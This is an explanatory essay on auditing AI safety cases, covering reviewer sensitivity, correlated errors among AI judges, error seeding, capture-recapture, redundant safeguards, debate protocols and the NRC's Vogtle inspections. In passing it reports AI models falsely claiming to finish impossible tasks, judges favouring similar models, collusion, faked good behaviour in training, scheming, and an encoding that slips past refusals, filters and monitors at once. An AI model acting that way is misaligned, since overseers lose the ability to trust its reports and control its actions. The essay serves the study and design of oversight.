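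Their main reason is how developers train AI research agents. If people reward work that looks correct to them, training discourages the errors they notice and leaves the ones they don't. Suppose an agent makes 100 obvious errors, of which reviewers catch 90%, and 100 subtle ones, of which they catch 10%. Their overall sensitivity is 50%. If training removes exactly the errors they caught, 10 obvious errors and 90 subtle ones remain. The agent now makes half as many errors, but the reviewers' sensitivity has fallen to 18%, so a figure measured before training would be much too high.

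Bowkis and colleagues give several other reasons. AI agents may make mistakes that no human researcher would, so reviewers do not think to look for them. Agents may also use arguments that people cannot follow, or produce so much work that reviewers have to hurry. If agents design the measures that later research tries to improve, a flaw in one measure spreads to all the work that uses it.

Most sciences correct such errors eventually. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a medium called the aether, until experiments and a better theory led them to abandon the idea. Bowkis and colleagues think AI safety cannot rely on this kind of correction, because a developer might discover the mistake only after deploying a dangerous model.

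This is an argument that Bowkis and colleagues do not test by comparing how often reviewers miss errors in AI-written and human-written research. As evidence that the problem has begun, they cite OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished an impossible coding task in 29% of samples, but they acknowledge that reviewers can still catch many such errors fairly easily. On the Auditing Sabotage Bench, a 2026 test of how well reviewers find faults in research code, the best AI auditor's first proposed fix was right for 42% of the faulty projects, compared with 38% for people with AI assistance. These rates suggest that the sensitivity of a careful review can be well below 0.7, but they are not evidence that AI authorship is the cause.

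### Whether AI models make the same mistakes

A checker short of time may use one AI model to review what another has written. This works less well if the two models make the same mistakes.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 349 models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions from one public leaderboard and 71 models on 14,042 questions from another. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong. The average was 42% on the first leaderboard, where random guessing would give 13%, and 60% on the second, where it would give 33%. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, and so did accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

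Kim and colleagues also had models mark each other's answers without an answer key. The markers overrated models weaker than themselves, because they accepted any wrong answer they would have given too. An AI checker could pass a false claim for the same reason.

Two accurate models will agree on most questions simply because both are usually right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, designed a measure called CAPA to allow for this. If *a* is how often two models agree and *e* is how often two independent models of the same accuracy would agree, then

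CAPA = (*a* − *e*) / (1 − *e*).

A score of 0 means that the models agree no more than independent ones would, and 1 is the maximum. Suppose two models are each right 90% of the time on questions with four options. If they were independent, both would be right 81% of the time and they would choose the same wrong answer 0.3% of the time, so *e* is 81.3%. If they actually agree on 91% of the questions, CAPA is about 0.52. The full version also uses the probability each model gives to each option.

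Goel and colleagues calculated CAPA for 130 models and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when different developers had built them. They also had nine models judge the answers of 39 others. The judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. Goel and colleagues caution that their results show only a correlation, and that they measured similarity only on multiple-choice questions.

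Newer models show the same pattern. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better of two responses in 400 pairs from a standard test set. Each model was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. Five smaller models with published weights were right 66% of the time, and their errors had a correlation of 0.20.

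These figures give a rough estimate of how well one model would catch another's mistakes. Suppose two models each have an error rate *e*, and their errors have a correlation of ρ. The probability that both are wrong is *e*² + ρ*e*(1 − *e*). Dividing by *e* gives the probability that the second is wrong when the first is, and subtracting the result from 1 gives the second model's sensitivity to the first one's errors:

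*s* = (1 − *e*)(1 − ρ).

With an error rate of 8% and a correlation of 0.56, *s* is 0.92 × 0.44, or about 0.40, so a reviewer that is right 92% of the time overall would catch only about 40% of the other model's mistakes. If ten of 200 claims were false and the misses were independent from claim to claim, 50 checks at that sensitivity would expose at least one error 65% of the time. On a second set of responses, where the three models were right only 71% of the time and the correlation was 0.60, the estimated sensitivity is 28%.

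Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of the strongest models and those of the smaller ones. By similar arithmetic, one of the smaller models would catch about 55% of a strong model's mistakes, more than another strong model would. But it would also reject about a third of the correct answers, and a person would have to look into every false alarm.

Adding more AI reviewers and taking a vote does little to fix shared errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) asked nine models from seven families to decide whether one sentence followed from another. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. The correct answer was whatever most of 100 human annotators had chosen, so some of these errors may be reasonable disagreements.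 However, the difficulty of the items explained only a small part of the gap between these results and what independent errors would produce.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a similar result for legal questions. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote of 15 models was right on only 84.3%. The best single model was right on 90.5%. Using a different type of AI judge may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors between language models and "decision models", another type of AI judge, though it tested only two decision models.

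Human reviewers' errors may be less correlated than those of AI models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between three AI models' errors on 568 forecasting questions, and cites earlier research in which the correlation for human forecasters was usually 0.1 to 0.3. The people and the models answered different questions, so the comparison is loose.

None of these experiments used claims from a safety case. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) is a closer comparison. It tested AI reviewers on 150 errors planted in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, apparently written by Claude Opus 4.6. Two fresh reviews by Opus together found 64 of the errors, while one review by Opus and one by GPT-5.4 found 85. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did almost as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than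 a different one.

### Planting known errors

A checker can measure sensitivity by error seeding, which means planting known errors and counting how many a review finds. A third party copies the safety case, changes some true claims in the copy to false ones, and records the changes. The checker reviews the copy without knowing which claims the third party changed. The third party then removes the planted errors so that they don't count against the developer or stay in the case.

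If the checker examines 20 planted errors and finds 14, its estimated sensitivity is 70%. Twenty errors are too few for a precise estimate, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 46% to 88%. For 50 checks of a list with ten false claims, sensitivities in that range give a 71% to 92% chance of exposing at least one. If the checker also found seven of the developer's own errors, a sensitivity of 70% would suggest that the claims examined contained about ten of them.

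The estimate applies to real errors only if the planted ones are about as hard to find. In Song's experiment, GPT-5.4 found 58% of the factual errors but only 21% of the places where a necessary function was missing. A third party who planted only wrong numbers would conclude that the reviewer was good but learn little about whether it notices omissions. Reviewers who know they are being tested may also work harder than usual.

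A third party can't plant an error it doesn't know about. If it also trusts the faulty fine-tuning recipe, none of its planted errors will involve the recipe, and the checker could find them all and still miss the flaw. A partial remedy is to plant mistakes that earlier reviewers missed and that were discovered only later, such as the open internet connection in Irregular's test environments. This would test whether the checker misses the kinds of mistakes that other people once missed.

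### Comparing two reviewers

Capture-recapture can estimate how many errors two reviewers both missed, without anyone having to plant errors first. Biologists use it to count animals. For example, they catch and mark some fish, release them, and later check what share of a second catch is marked.

Suppose two reviewers separately check the same 100 subclaims. The first finds 12 errors, the second finds ten, and eight of these are the same. The first reviewer therefore found eight of the second's ten errors, or 80%. If the reviewers' misses are independent, the first reviewer should also have found about 80% of all the errors. Twelve is 80% of 15, so the estimated total is 15. In general, if the reviewers find *A* and *B* errors and have *M* in common, the estimate is

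total errors ≈ *A* × *B* / *M*.

Together, the reviewers found 12 + 10 − 8 = 14 different errors, so the estimate implies that only one remains.

If some errors are easy for both reviewers to find and others are hard for both, the reviewers will find more of the same errors than independent reviewers would. *M* is then too large and the estimate too low. Suppose there are really 20 errors, so the first reviewer found 60% of them and the second found 50%. Independent reviewers would both have found about 20 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 6 of the errors, and the formula would have given 12 × 10/6 = 20. With eight found by both, it gives 15, and the reviewers would think that one error remained to be found when there were six. The extra overlap also makes each reviewer look better than they are. For example, the first reviewer's sensitivity appears to be 80% when it is 60%.

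Errors that neither reviewer can see don't affect the estimate. If the faulty recipe made another ten subclaims false and both reviewers trusted it, *A*, *B* and *M* would stay the same, and so would the estimate of 15.

The estimate can also be too high. If one reviewer specialises in code and the other in statistics, they may find few of the same problems even when together they have found nearly all of them. The estimate is more likely to be too low when the two reviewers have similar training, or are AI models with correlated errors.

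Song's data show how large the bias can be. One fresh review by Claude Opus 4.6 found 56 of the 150 planted errors, one by GPT-5.4 found 64, and both found 35 of the same errors. Independent reviewers with those detection rates would have had about 24 in common. Capture-recapture estimates the total as 56 × 64/35, or about 102 errors, which implies that the two reviews together missed 17, but they actually missed 65. A program matched the reviewers' comments to the planted errors, and Song did not check its matches by hand.

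A checker can combine the two methods by planting errors and then applying capture-recapture to them. In Song's experiment, the estimate was 68% of the true total, so a checker using the same two reviewers on similar material could divide later estimates by 0.68. The correction would not account for kinds of error that nobody thought to plant.

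## From checked claims to the risk of the whole system

Even an exact count of the false subclaims in a safety case is not enough to calculate the probability that the top claim is true. That probability also depends on whether the argument needs every subclaim to be true or includes some as backups for others, and on whether the subclaims tend to be false together.

### When the top claim needs every subclaim

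Suppose the top claim is true only if 100 subclaims are all true, and each has a 99% chance of being true. The chance that all 100 are true can be anything from 0 to 99%.

The upper limit comes from the weakest subclaim, since all 100 cannot be true more often than the least likely of them is. If *p*ᵢ is the probability that subclaim *i* is true, then

*P*(all true) ≤ the smallest *p*ᵢ.

For the lower limit, add up the chances that each subclaim is false. The total is at least as large as the chance that one or more are false, because it counts a situation with several false subclaims several times. Therefore

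*P*(all true) ≥ 1 − [(1 − *p*₁) + (1 − *p*₂) + … + (1 − *p*_N)].

One hundred doubts of 1% add up to 100%, so the lower limit is zero.

Both extremes can occur. Suppose a disk fault has corrupted exactly one of 100 test results and nobody knows which. Each result is 99% likely to be right, but the chance that all are right is zero. Suppose instead that all 100 results are right if one measuring tool works and all are wrong if it doesn't, and that the tool is 99% likely to work. Each result is again 99% likely to be right, but the chance that all are right is now also 99%. If the results are independent, the chance that all are right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, about 37%.

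Positive correlation therefore makes an argument that needs every subclaim more likely to hold. If errors have a correlation of 0.05, and the error rate varies along the same kind of smooth curve as before, the chance that all 100 subclaims are true rises from 37% to about 70%. In the invented case, each subclaim is 99% likely to be true, so the chance that all 200 are true is 13% under independence. If the ten subclaims in each of the 20 groups were either all true or all false, that chance would rise to 0.99²⁰, or 82%.

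In both versions, an average of two of the 200 subclaims are false. But when at least one is false, the independent version has about two false subclaims and the grouped version has about 11. A developer who points out that correlation raises the chance of a perfect case should also expect more of the case to be wrong when it is not perfect.

The top claim also depends on its warrants, which can fail even when every subclaim is true. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) points out that complex systems often fail because of unexpected interactions between parts that all work as specified. Its examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. If a necessary warrant is only 80% likely to be true, the case can't justify more than 80% confidence in its conclusion, however many subclaims a checker confirms.

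### When safeguards back each other up

Correlation has the opposite effect when safeguards are redundant, meaning the system is safe as long as at least one works. Suppose a developer relies on three layers to stop criminals from getting help with a cyberattack: the model's refusals, a filter on its answers, and a monitor that suspends suspicious accounts. Each layer fails against one attack in 100. If the failures are independent, all three fail against one attack in a million.

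Now suppose that 5% of each layer's failures come from a common cause that disables all three, such as a way of encoding text that none of them can read. The common cause occurs with probability 0.05 × 0.01, or 0.0005. The remaining failures are independent and coincide with probability 0.0095³, which is less than one in a million. The chance of joint failure is therefore about 5 in 10,000, roughly 500 times what it would be if the layers were independent.

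Adding a fourth layer that the same encoding defeats would leave the risk at 5 in 10,000. Reducing the shared 5% to 1% would lower the risk to about 1 in 10,000. Reliability engineers call this share the beta factor, and for duplicated hardware they often assume it is a few per cent. It is sometimes far higher, as at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in 2011, where a single tsunami knocked out nearly all the emergency diesel generators.

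The share could also be high for safeguards built from similar AI models. Hossain and colleagues found an error rate of 8% and a correlation of 0.56 for the strongest models. Two filters with those figures would fail together 4.8% of the time, compared with 0.64% if they were independent. The figures for real filters could be quite different.

The small example "A and (B or C)", where B and C are the claims about the model's refusals and the filter, shows how correlation can change a checker's priorities. With independent claims, B had a Birnbaum importance of only 0.099. If B and C are always both true or both false, the chance that at least one is true is just 0.9, so the top claim's probability drops from 98% to 0.99 × 0.9, or 89%. The top claim now has a probability of 0.99 if B is true and zero if B is false. This raises B's importance to 0.99, close to the maximum of 1, even though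 B's own probability hasn't changed.

Correlated errors also change what a clean sample means. Under the mixed plan, a clean sample was consistent with eight false subclaims among the 85 pairs. If these were scattered at random, the chance of a failed pair would be 16%. If the subclaims in each pair are always both true or both false, the eight make four failed pairs, and the case is certain to fail. The checker would be equally likely to get a clean sample in both situations.

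### Separate teams, similar failures

A developer might argue that safeguards are independent because different teams built them. Software engineers once made the same argument for "N-version programming", in which several teams write the same program separately and the system acts on the output that most versions agree on.

Knight and Leveson tested the argument in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Working separately, students at two universities wrote 27 programs to the same specification for a simplified missile-defence problem. Knight and Leveson ran every program on a million test inputs. The programs were very reliable individually, and six never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, roughly ten times as many as would be expected if their failures were independent. Eight programs failed together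 on two of those inputs.

Supporters of N-version programming objected that students working without an industrial development process were a poor test of the method. Even so, the result showed that writing programs separately is not enough to make their failures independent. Redundancy still helped, since a majority vote of three programs was usually much more reliable than one program.

Eckhardt and Lee had already published an explanation in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Multiversion Software Subject to Coincident Errors* (1985). Some inputs are harder than others, and teams that never speak to each other still tend to fail on the hard ones. Let θ(*x*) be the share of all the programs that teams might write which would fail on input *x*. A randomly chosen program fails with probability E[θ], the average of θ over all inputs. Two programs written separately both fail on *x* with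 probability θ(*x*)², so their overall chance of failing together is

E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The first term is the chance of joint failure under independence. The variance is positive whenever some inputs are harder than others, so joint failures are more common than they would be if failures were independent.

Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, each program fails on half of those, and no program fails on the rest. Each program then fails on 0.5% of inputs. If their failures were independent, two programs would both fail on one input in 40,000, but they both fail on one in 400.

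Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) analysed the faults in the 27 programs and found that some programs failed on the same inputs because of quite different errors. A checker could therefore compare two safeguards line by line, find no fault in common and still be wrong to call them independent.

Littlewood and Miller (1989) extended the model to teams that use different methods, so inputs that are hard for one team may be easy for the other. A covariance then replaces the variance, and if it is negative, joint failures are rarer than they would be under independence. This is a reason to combine different kinds of safeguard. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend surrounding AI components with simpler guards, some of them built and verified by conventional engineering. They concede that this is difficult when a guard needs AI to understand its surroundings, as in a self-driving car.

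### Failure modes that alignment techniques share

In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) ask whether different techniques for training an AI system to be safe would fail under the same conditions. If ten techniques each had a 10% chance of failing, there would be a one in ten billion chance of all ten failing together if the failures were independent, and a 10% chance if they were perfectly correlated.

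They compare seven techniques against seven "failure modes", meaning conditions in which a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing. Three of the techniques already fit into the way developers train their models: training on human ratings of a model's answers, on ratings from another AI system, or on labels from a weaker supervisor ("weak-to-strong" training). In AI debate, two systems argue in front of a judge. In representation engineering, researchers find and alter the patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty. The table gives their assessment of these five techniques for six of the failure modes.

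| Condition | Training on ratings or on a weaker supervisor's labels | Debate | Representation engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI abilities jump suddenly or far exceed those of people | May fail | May fail | Holds |
| The model learns early in training to fake good behaviour | May fail | Holds | May fail |
| AI systems collude | May fail, except with human ratings | May fail | Holds |
| Fine-tuning on a narrow task makes the model misbehave broadly | May fail | May fail | Holds |
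| Judging an answer is hardly easier than producing it | May fail | May fail | Holds |
| The model carries the wrong lesson from training into new situations | May fail | May fail | May fail |

The three methods in the first column are cheap and easy to combine, but they are weak under nearly the same conditions, so combining them adds little protection. Debate and representation engineering compensate for most of each other's weaknesses, although nobody had shown that debate works in a highly capable general-purpose system. The remaining condition is whether developers will adopt a technique that is expensive or makes a model less useful. This is the main obstacle to "Scientist AI", a proposed system that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own. It is the only one of the seven techniques that Dung and Mai consider safe from the problem in the table's last row.

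Dung and Mai conclude that a less reliable technique can be worth more than a more reliable one if it fails under different conditions. Suppose an existing safeguard fails 10% of the time. Adding a second that fails 5% of the time overall, but 40% of the time when the first fails, would leave both failing in 4% of cases. Adding instead one that fails 20% of the time, independently of the first, would leave both failing in 2% of cases.

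Dung and Mai call their comparison exploratory, and it consists of judgements rather than measurements. They do not estimate how likely each condition is or how often a technique would fail under it, so nobody could calculate a beta factor from their table. Their table and text are also inconsistent about whether iterated amplification, the seventh technique, is vulnerable to deception and collusion. But a checker can still use the comparison to choose specific questions to ask when a safety case relies on several training methods as if they were separate layers.

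### Ten papers that rest on one theory

Pieces of evidence can share a cause of failure, just as safeguards can. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers on scheming. These might all depend on the same theory, and some invented numbers show how much that would matter.

Suppose the initial probability that the model is scheming is 20%, and each of ten papers' results is three times as likely if the model is not scheming. If the papers are independent, the odds of scheming fall from 1 to 4 by a factor of 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, which leaves a probability of about 4 in a million.

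Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case a scheming model would produce the same results as an honest one. Relative to an honest model, the chance that a scheming one would produce all ten results is

0.9 × (1/3)¹⁰ + 0.1 ≈ 0.1.

Together, the ten papers therefore reduce the odds of scheming only by a factor of ten, to a probability of 2.4%. The first two papers alone would have reduced the probability to 4.8%, and a hundred more could not reduce it below 2.4%.

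### Why prover-estimator debate needs independent evidence

Some researchers hope that AI systems can help people judge arguments too long for anyone to read. In AI debate, one system breaks a question into smaller claims, an opponent disputes one of them, and they repeat this until the remaining claim is simple enough for a person to judge. A dishonest debater can exploit this by splitting a false argument so that neither side can find the flaw.

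Suppose the debater argues that a large number is prime by listing ranges and claiming that each contains no factor of it. A quick test may show the opponent that the number isn't prime, but finding a factor could take too long for any computer. The opponent then knows that one of the claims about the ranges is false but can't tell which.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) proposes different rules. A prover, Alice, breaks the question into subclaims, and an estimator, Bob, gives each a probability. Alice then picks a subclaim to pursue and earns a reward if she correctly predicts whether Bob's estimate was too high or too low. With 100 ranges, Bob can give each a 1% chance of containing the factor. Alice cannot find the factor either, so she gains almost nothing by disputing any one estimate, and Bob no longer has to find the flaw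 to win.

These rules make some correct arguments hard to defend. If a conclusion needs 100 subclaims and Bob rates each at 99% instead of the correct 100%, the conclusion's probability can fall to 37%. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require honest arguments to be "stable", which means that if every subclaim's probability changes by less than a small amount ε, the conclusion's probability must change by less than ρε, where ρ is below 1.

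Few long arguments are stable to begin with. To make one stable, the protocol's designers replace each basic question with a majority vote over many pieces of evidence, so that a few errors rarely change the answer. The vote works only if each piece of evidence would very probably be right even after the judge learned the others' results. Pieces of evidence that share a blind spot fail this condition, because one wrong result makes the others likely to be wrong too.

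According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, stability on its own affects only usefulness, not safety, because Bob can still beat a dishonest Alice when an argument is unstable. Independence does affect safety if the debate uses majority votes. The debaters then argue about what most of the evidence shows, and if most of it shares an error, even honest debaters will reach the wrong conclusion. The protocol cannot check whether the evidence is independent, so a person has to establish that in some other way. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how to do so in general.

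*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines a safety case for an AI research agent trained in this way. The case needs four main claims: that training has brought the debaters close to their best strategies, that the agent rarely makes mistakes when they play those strategies, that its error rate stays low once it is in use, and that its work can tolerate that rate. If each claim were 95% likely, the chance that all four are true would be between 80% and 95%, a much narrower range than for 100 claims.

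Buhl and colleagues do not think anyone could make a strong case of this kind yet. They suggest that a developer could combine this kind of argument with independent ones, such as tests of the agent's behaviour, so that the whole case could be decent even if each argument had flaws. This also requires the arguments to be independent, and the same faulty theory could weaken several of them.

Practical tests of the protocol have only begun. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou used it to train language models on long reasoning tasks with checkable answers, and report that its theoretical assumptions did not hold. The assumptions they examined concern how well models learn from the rewards, which is a separate problem from correlated evidence.

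### How often a majority of correlated tests can be wrong

*Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, the unreviewed forum post with the example of 11 tests, also proposes an upper bound on how often a majority vote can fail. The bound uses the one-sided Chebyshev inequality, and its only required inputs are the error rate of a single test and the correlation between errors.

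Suppose a developer runs *s* tests, each wrong with probability *e*, which is below one half, and every pair of errors has correlation *r*. Let *W* be the share of tests that are wrong. Its average is *e*, and by the same calculation as for groups of claims, its variance is

*V* = *e*(1 − *e*)[1 + (*s* − 1)*r*]/*s*.

The majority is wrong only if *W* is at least one half, which means that it exceeds its average by at least *t* = ½ − *e*. Take any positive number *u*. Whenever the majority is wrong, (*W* − *e* + *u*)² is at least (*t* + *u*)², and a square is never negative. The probability of a wrong majority therefore cannot exceed the average of the first square divided by the second:

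*P*(majority wrong) ≤ (*V* + *u*²)/(*t* + *u*)².

Setting *u* to *V*/*t* makes the right-hand side as small as possible and gives

*P*(majority wrong) ≤ *V*/(*V* + *t*²).

With 11 tests, an error rate of 10% and a correlation of 0.05, the ceiling is 7.1%. An unlimited number of tests would lower it only to 2.7%. With a correlation of 0.2, even an unlimited number of tests leaves the ceiling at about 10%, which is the error rate of a single test.

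The inequality is correct, but the post is wrong to describe complete shared failure as the worst case. If all 11 tests always fail together, the correlation is 1 and the ceiling is 36%, but the majority is wrong only 10% of the time. A cause that spoils six tests at a time is worse. It can occur 18% of the time while each test is still wrong only 10% of the time, and the majority is wrong whenever it occurs. A checker who looks only for causes that would invalidate all the evidence could therefore miss the more dangerous ones.

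For safety cases, the ceiling is mainly useful as a warning. If each test is wrong 10% of the time, guaranteeing that a majority is wrong less than 1% of the time requires a correlation below about 0.02, even with unlimited tests. Hossain and colleagues found correlations of 0.20 and 0.56 between AI models. Confirming that a correlation is as low as 0.02 would also take a long record of past errors, which a new kind of test does not have.

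### Possible remedies

A developer that relies on independence can state it as a separate claim. It belongs with the warrants on the claim list, so the checker always examines it. Given Eckhardt and Lee's result, a claim that two safeguards are fully independent would probably be false, so it is better to claim a limit on how often they fail together.

In the small example, the developer could claim that the filter fails against at most 20% of the attacks that get past the model's refusals. Since refusals fail 10% of the time, both would then fail at most 2% of the time. Adding the 1% doubt about A brings the total to at most 3%, so the top claim has a probability of at least 97%. This bound does not assume independence.

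A checker can test such a claim directly by collecting attacks that get past the refusals and trying them on the filter. If the filter stops all 14 attacks in a random sample, the checker can rule out a failure rate of 20% or more at 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate of 1% or more would take 299 attacks, all of them stopped. The result applies only if the attacks resemble those that criminals would use, which also needs evidence.

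Independence between pieces of research is harder to test, because nobody can run them against a set of attacks. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could argue about how the evidence is connected. According to the forum post, this could lead to a regress, because the evidence for independence may itself contain a shared mistake.

Bowkis and colleagues point to Bayesian networks as another possible remedy. Bloomfield and Rushby proposed using them in Assurance 2.0, their approach to building and reviewing safety cases, to map how pieces of evidence depend on each other. A shared method has its own node in the network, with arrows to every claim that relies on it.

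Suppose the fine-tuning recipe in the invented case has a 90% chance of working. If it works, each of its ten test results has a 99% chance of being right. If it doesn't, each has a 10% chance. Any one result is then about 90% likely to be right. Multiplying the ten probabilities as if they were independent gives a 35% chance that all ten are right, whereas the network gives 81%. If a group claim needed only one of the ten results to be right, assuming independence would put its chance of failure near zero, but the network gives about 3.5%, because a failed recipe could make all ten wrong.

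A network includes only the causes that someone thought to draw. If the developer leaves out a shared assumption, the claims will appear unconnected in the network, and its precise output may make the mistake look more credible. The probabilities are usually expert judgements, and Graydon and Holloway's objections to calculated confidence apply to them. A checker can get some of the benefit without trusting the numbers by asking the developer to draw the network and then looking for missing arrows.

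A developer can also rely on fewer, stronger pieces of evidence, which leaves fewer connections to understand. In the example of the ten papers, adding one equally strong (threefold) paper unconnected to the shared theory would reduce the probability of scheming from 2.4% to 0.8%, a larger reduction than any number of further papers based on that theory could achieve.

Bowkis and colleagues suggest training an AI agent to condense a large body of research into a few new studies that people could check thoroughly. A second agent would read only those studies and try to predict the conclusions of the original research, and the first agent's score would depend on how well it did. This would reward the first agent for capturing the original findings, whether or not they are true. If all the original papers share a mistake, the first agent could get a perfect score by repeating it in the new studies.

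## Grouping claims by shared cause and following up errors

A checker who suspects that certain claims share a cause can group the claims by suspected cause and draw some at random from each group, which statisticians call stratified sampling. The checker can do much of this grouping from the developer's records of which recipe, grader, data set or AI agent produced each result.

### Drawing from every group

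In the invented case, the 200 subclaims fall into 20 groups of ten. Suppose every subclaim in one group is false and the checker has time for 20 checks. A random draw from the full list leaves about seven groups unchecked on average, and it misses the false group 34% of the time. If the checker instead draws one subclaim from each group, one of the 20 is certain to be false.

The table compares the two plans for other arrangements of errors, assuming perfect checks.

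| False claims among the 200 | Chance of finding an error with 20 random checks | Chance with one random check in each group |
|---|---|---|
| Ten, filling one group | 66% | 100% |
| Five, all in one group | 41% | 50% |
| Ten, in ten different groups | 66% | 65% |
| One | 10% | 10% |

Grouping doesn't change the chance of drawing a lone false claim, which is one in ten under either plan. Sorting the claims badly does little harm. For ten false claims, the worst arrangement is one in each of ten groups, which makes the chance of drawing at least one of them only about one percentage point lower than under the random draw. A developer that helps with the sorting could scatter the claims it is worried about across many groups, but it would gain almost nothing.

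The checker can still use a grouped sample to put an upper limit on the number of false claims. If 20 checks, one per group, find no errors, the list could plausibly contain up to 27 false claims, compared with 26 for a simple random sample. The checker can also rule out that any group is entirely false, if the checks do not miss errors.

Groups are rarely the same size. If one group has 40 claims and another has four, checking one claim in each gives the small group too much weight. To estimate the total number of false claims, the checker multiplies the share of checked claims that were false in each group by the group's size, then adds the results.

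A claim can also belong to several groups at once. It might share a fine-tuning recipe with nine other claims and a grader with 40. The checker can then make a table with a row for each recipe and a column for each grader, and choose claims so that every row and column gets at least one check. With 20 recipes and five graders, 20 checks could cover each recipe once and each grader four times.

### How the NRC inspected the Vogtle reactors

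The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) used a table of this kind to plan its inspections of Vogtle Units 3 and 4, two reactors in Georgia. Southern Nuclear held a combined licence for each, which let it build the reactor and then operate it once the NRC found that the plant met a list of criteria. The NRC calls the entries on this list ITAAC ("inspections, tests, analyses, and acceptance criteria"). Each one specifies what the company must examine and what result it must get. One entry required a coating in the containment building to have a density of at least 100 pounds per cubic foot.

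US law requires the list to be "necessary and sufficient" for reasonable assurance that the plant conforms to its licence and the NRC's rules. In safety-case terms, the main warrant is that satisfying the list provides this assurance. The NRC had to settle that warrant when it issued the licences in 2012, about a decade before it judged the finished plants.

The list shrank during construction. According to the NRC's *10 CFR 52.103(g) Basis Document Vogtle Electric Generating Plant, Unit 4*, the Unit 4 licence originally had 869 entries, 818 from the standard reactor design and 51 specific to the site. By July 2023 it had 364, because the NRC had approved requests to merge some entries and remove duplicates. Nist and Lopez-Santiago (2024), in *10 CFR Part 52 Construction Lessons-Learned Report*, explain that Southern Nuclear wanted to submit fewer notices, each of which had to go through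 several internal reviews. Some merged entries were so large that the company could not close them until near the end of construction. Merging also makes the share of entries inspected harder to interpret, since one entry may cover far more work than another.

Southern Nuclear carried out the required inspections, tests and analyses itself and sent the NRC a closure notice for each entry. NRC staff read every notice to check that the company had described the right activities, used a sound method and reported a result that met the criterion. They rejected notices with too little information. This review covered only the company's account, so inspectors examined a selected sample of entries on site to find out whether the account was true.

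To choose the sample, the NRC first sorted the entries into a matrix. Its 19 rows are mostly fields of construction, such as piping, valves, electrical cables and fire protection. Its six columns are types of inspection: as-built inspection, welding, construction testing, operational testing, qualification, and design and fabrication. Entries in the same cell form a "family", and each row and column has its own inspection procedure.

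Staff then scored the entries with the Analytic Hierarchy Process, a method for turning expert comparisons into numbers. The score measured how much assurance the NRC would gain by inspecting an entry, which is not quite the same as the entry's importance. Staff targeted every entry that scored 0.4 or more. At first they also targeted all entries on security, emergency planning and "design acceptance criteria", whatever their score. After later changes, the NRC had targeted about 38% of the Unit 4 entries, or roughly 138 if the percentage refers to the final list of 364.

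NRC's *Inspection Manual Chapter 2503* (2020) allows inspectors to "bundle" entries with similar commitments or tests under one inspection plan. Ideally they examine something from each entry in the bundle, but they can sign off a targeted entry without sampling it. They then rely on their inspections of the company's procedures for that kind of work and on samples from the rest of the bundle. If a schedule change makes a targeted weld unavailable, they can inspect a similar weld from an untargeted entry.

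Grouping claims makes sense if they are likely to be right or wrong together. Checking one claim from a group of ten will then reveal a fault they all share. It will probably miss a fault confined to one claim, and an inspector who approves the other nine unchecked has no direct evidence that they are free of such faults.

### What the inspections cost and what the NRC changed

The NRC had estimated that each reactor would need 15,000 hours of direct ITAAC inspection and 10,000 hours of inspection of the company's programmes, such as quality assurance. Nist and Lopez-Santiago report the actual figures as percentages of those estimates, which convert to the hours below.

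| | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct ITAAC inspection | About 19,400 hours | About 10,200 hours |
| Direct programme inspection | About 12,200 hours | About 7,000 hours |
| Inspection findings | 121 | 45 |

The ITAAC hours at Unit 4 average about 74 per targeted entry, or more than nine working days. Checking a subclaim in the invented case would be quicker, at two expert-days.

Nist and Lopez-Santiago concluded that the NRC had achieved its safety mission but had planned its sample too rigidly. As Southern Nuclear's construction schedule shifted, inspectors spent time "chasing" targeted items that were no longer available. Staff also had to inspect something for nearly every section of each inspection procedure, so they examined some low-risk matters.

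The cut-off of 0.4 also failed to account for similarity between entries. If ten similar entries scored above it, staff targeted all ten, even though they might have learned most of what they could from inspecting the first few. In the invented case, the equivalent would be checking all ten results from one fine-tuning recipe because each looks important.

The NRC originally required at least one inspection target in every family. It dropped this rule during construction because the rule applied no matter how low the risk or the value of the inspection. That saved time, but a family whose entries all score low can now go without any direct inspection. The scores underestimate the risk if a fault in an unimportant component has a cause that also affects important ones.

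Nist and Lopez-Santiago recommend that inspectors of future reactors group entries by common features, divide their time among the groups according to risk, and pick a representative sample from the work under way. They expect this to provide equal assurance with more flexibility. To avoid favoring the work that is easiest to see, inspectors could list the work available in each group that week and choose from the list at random.

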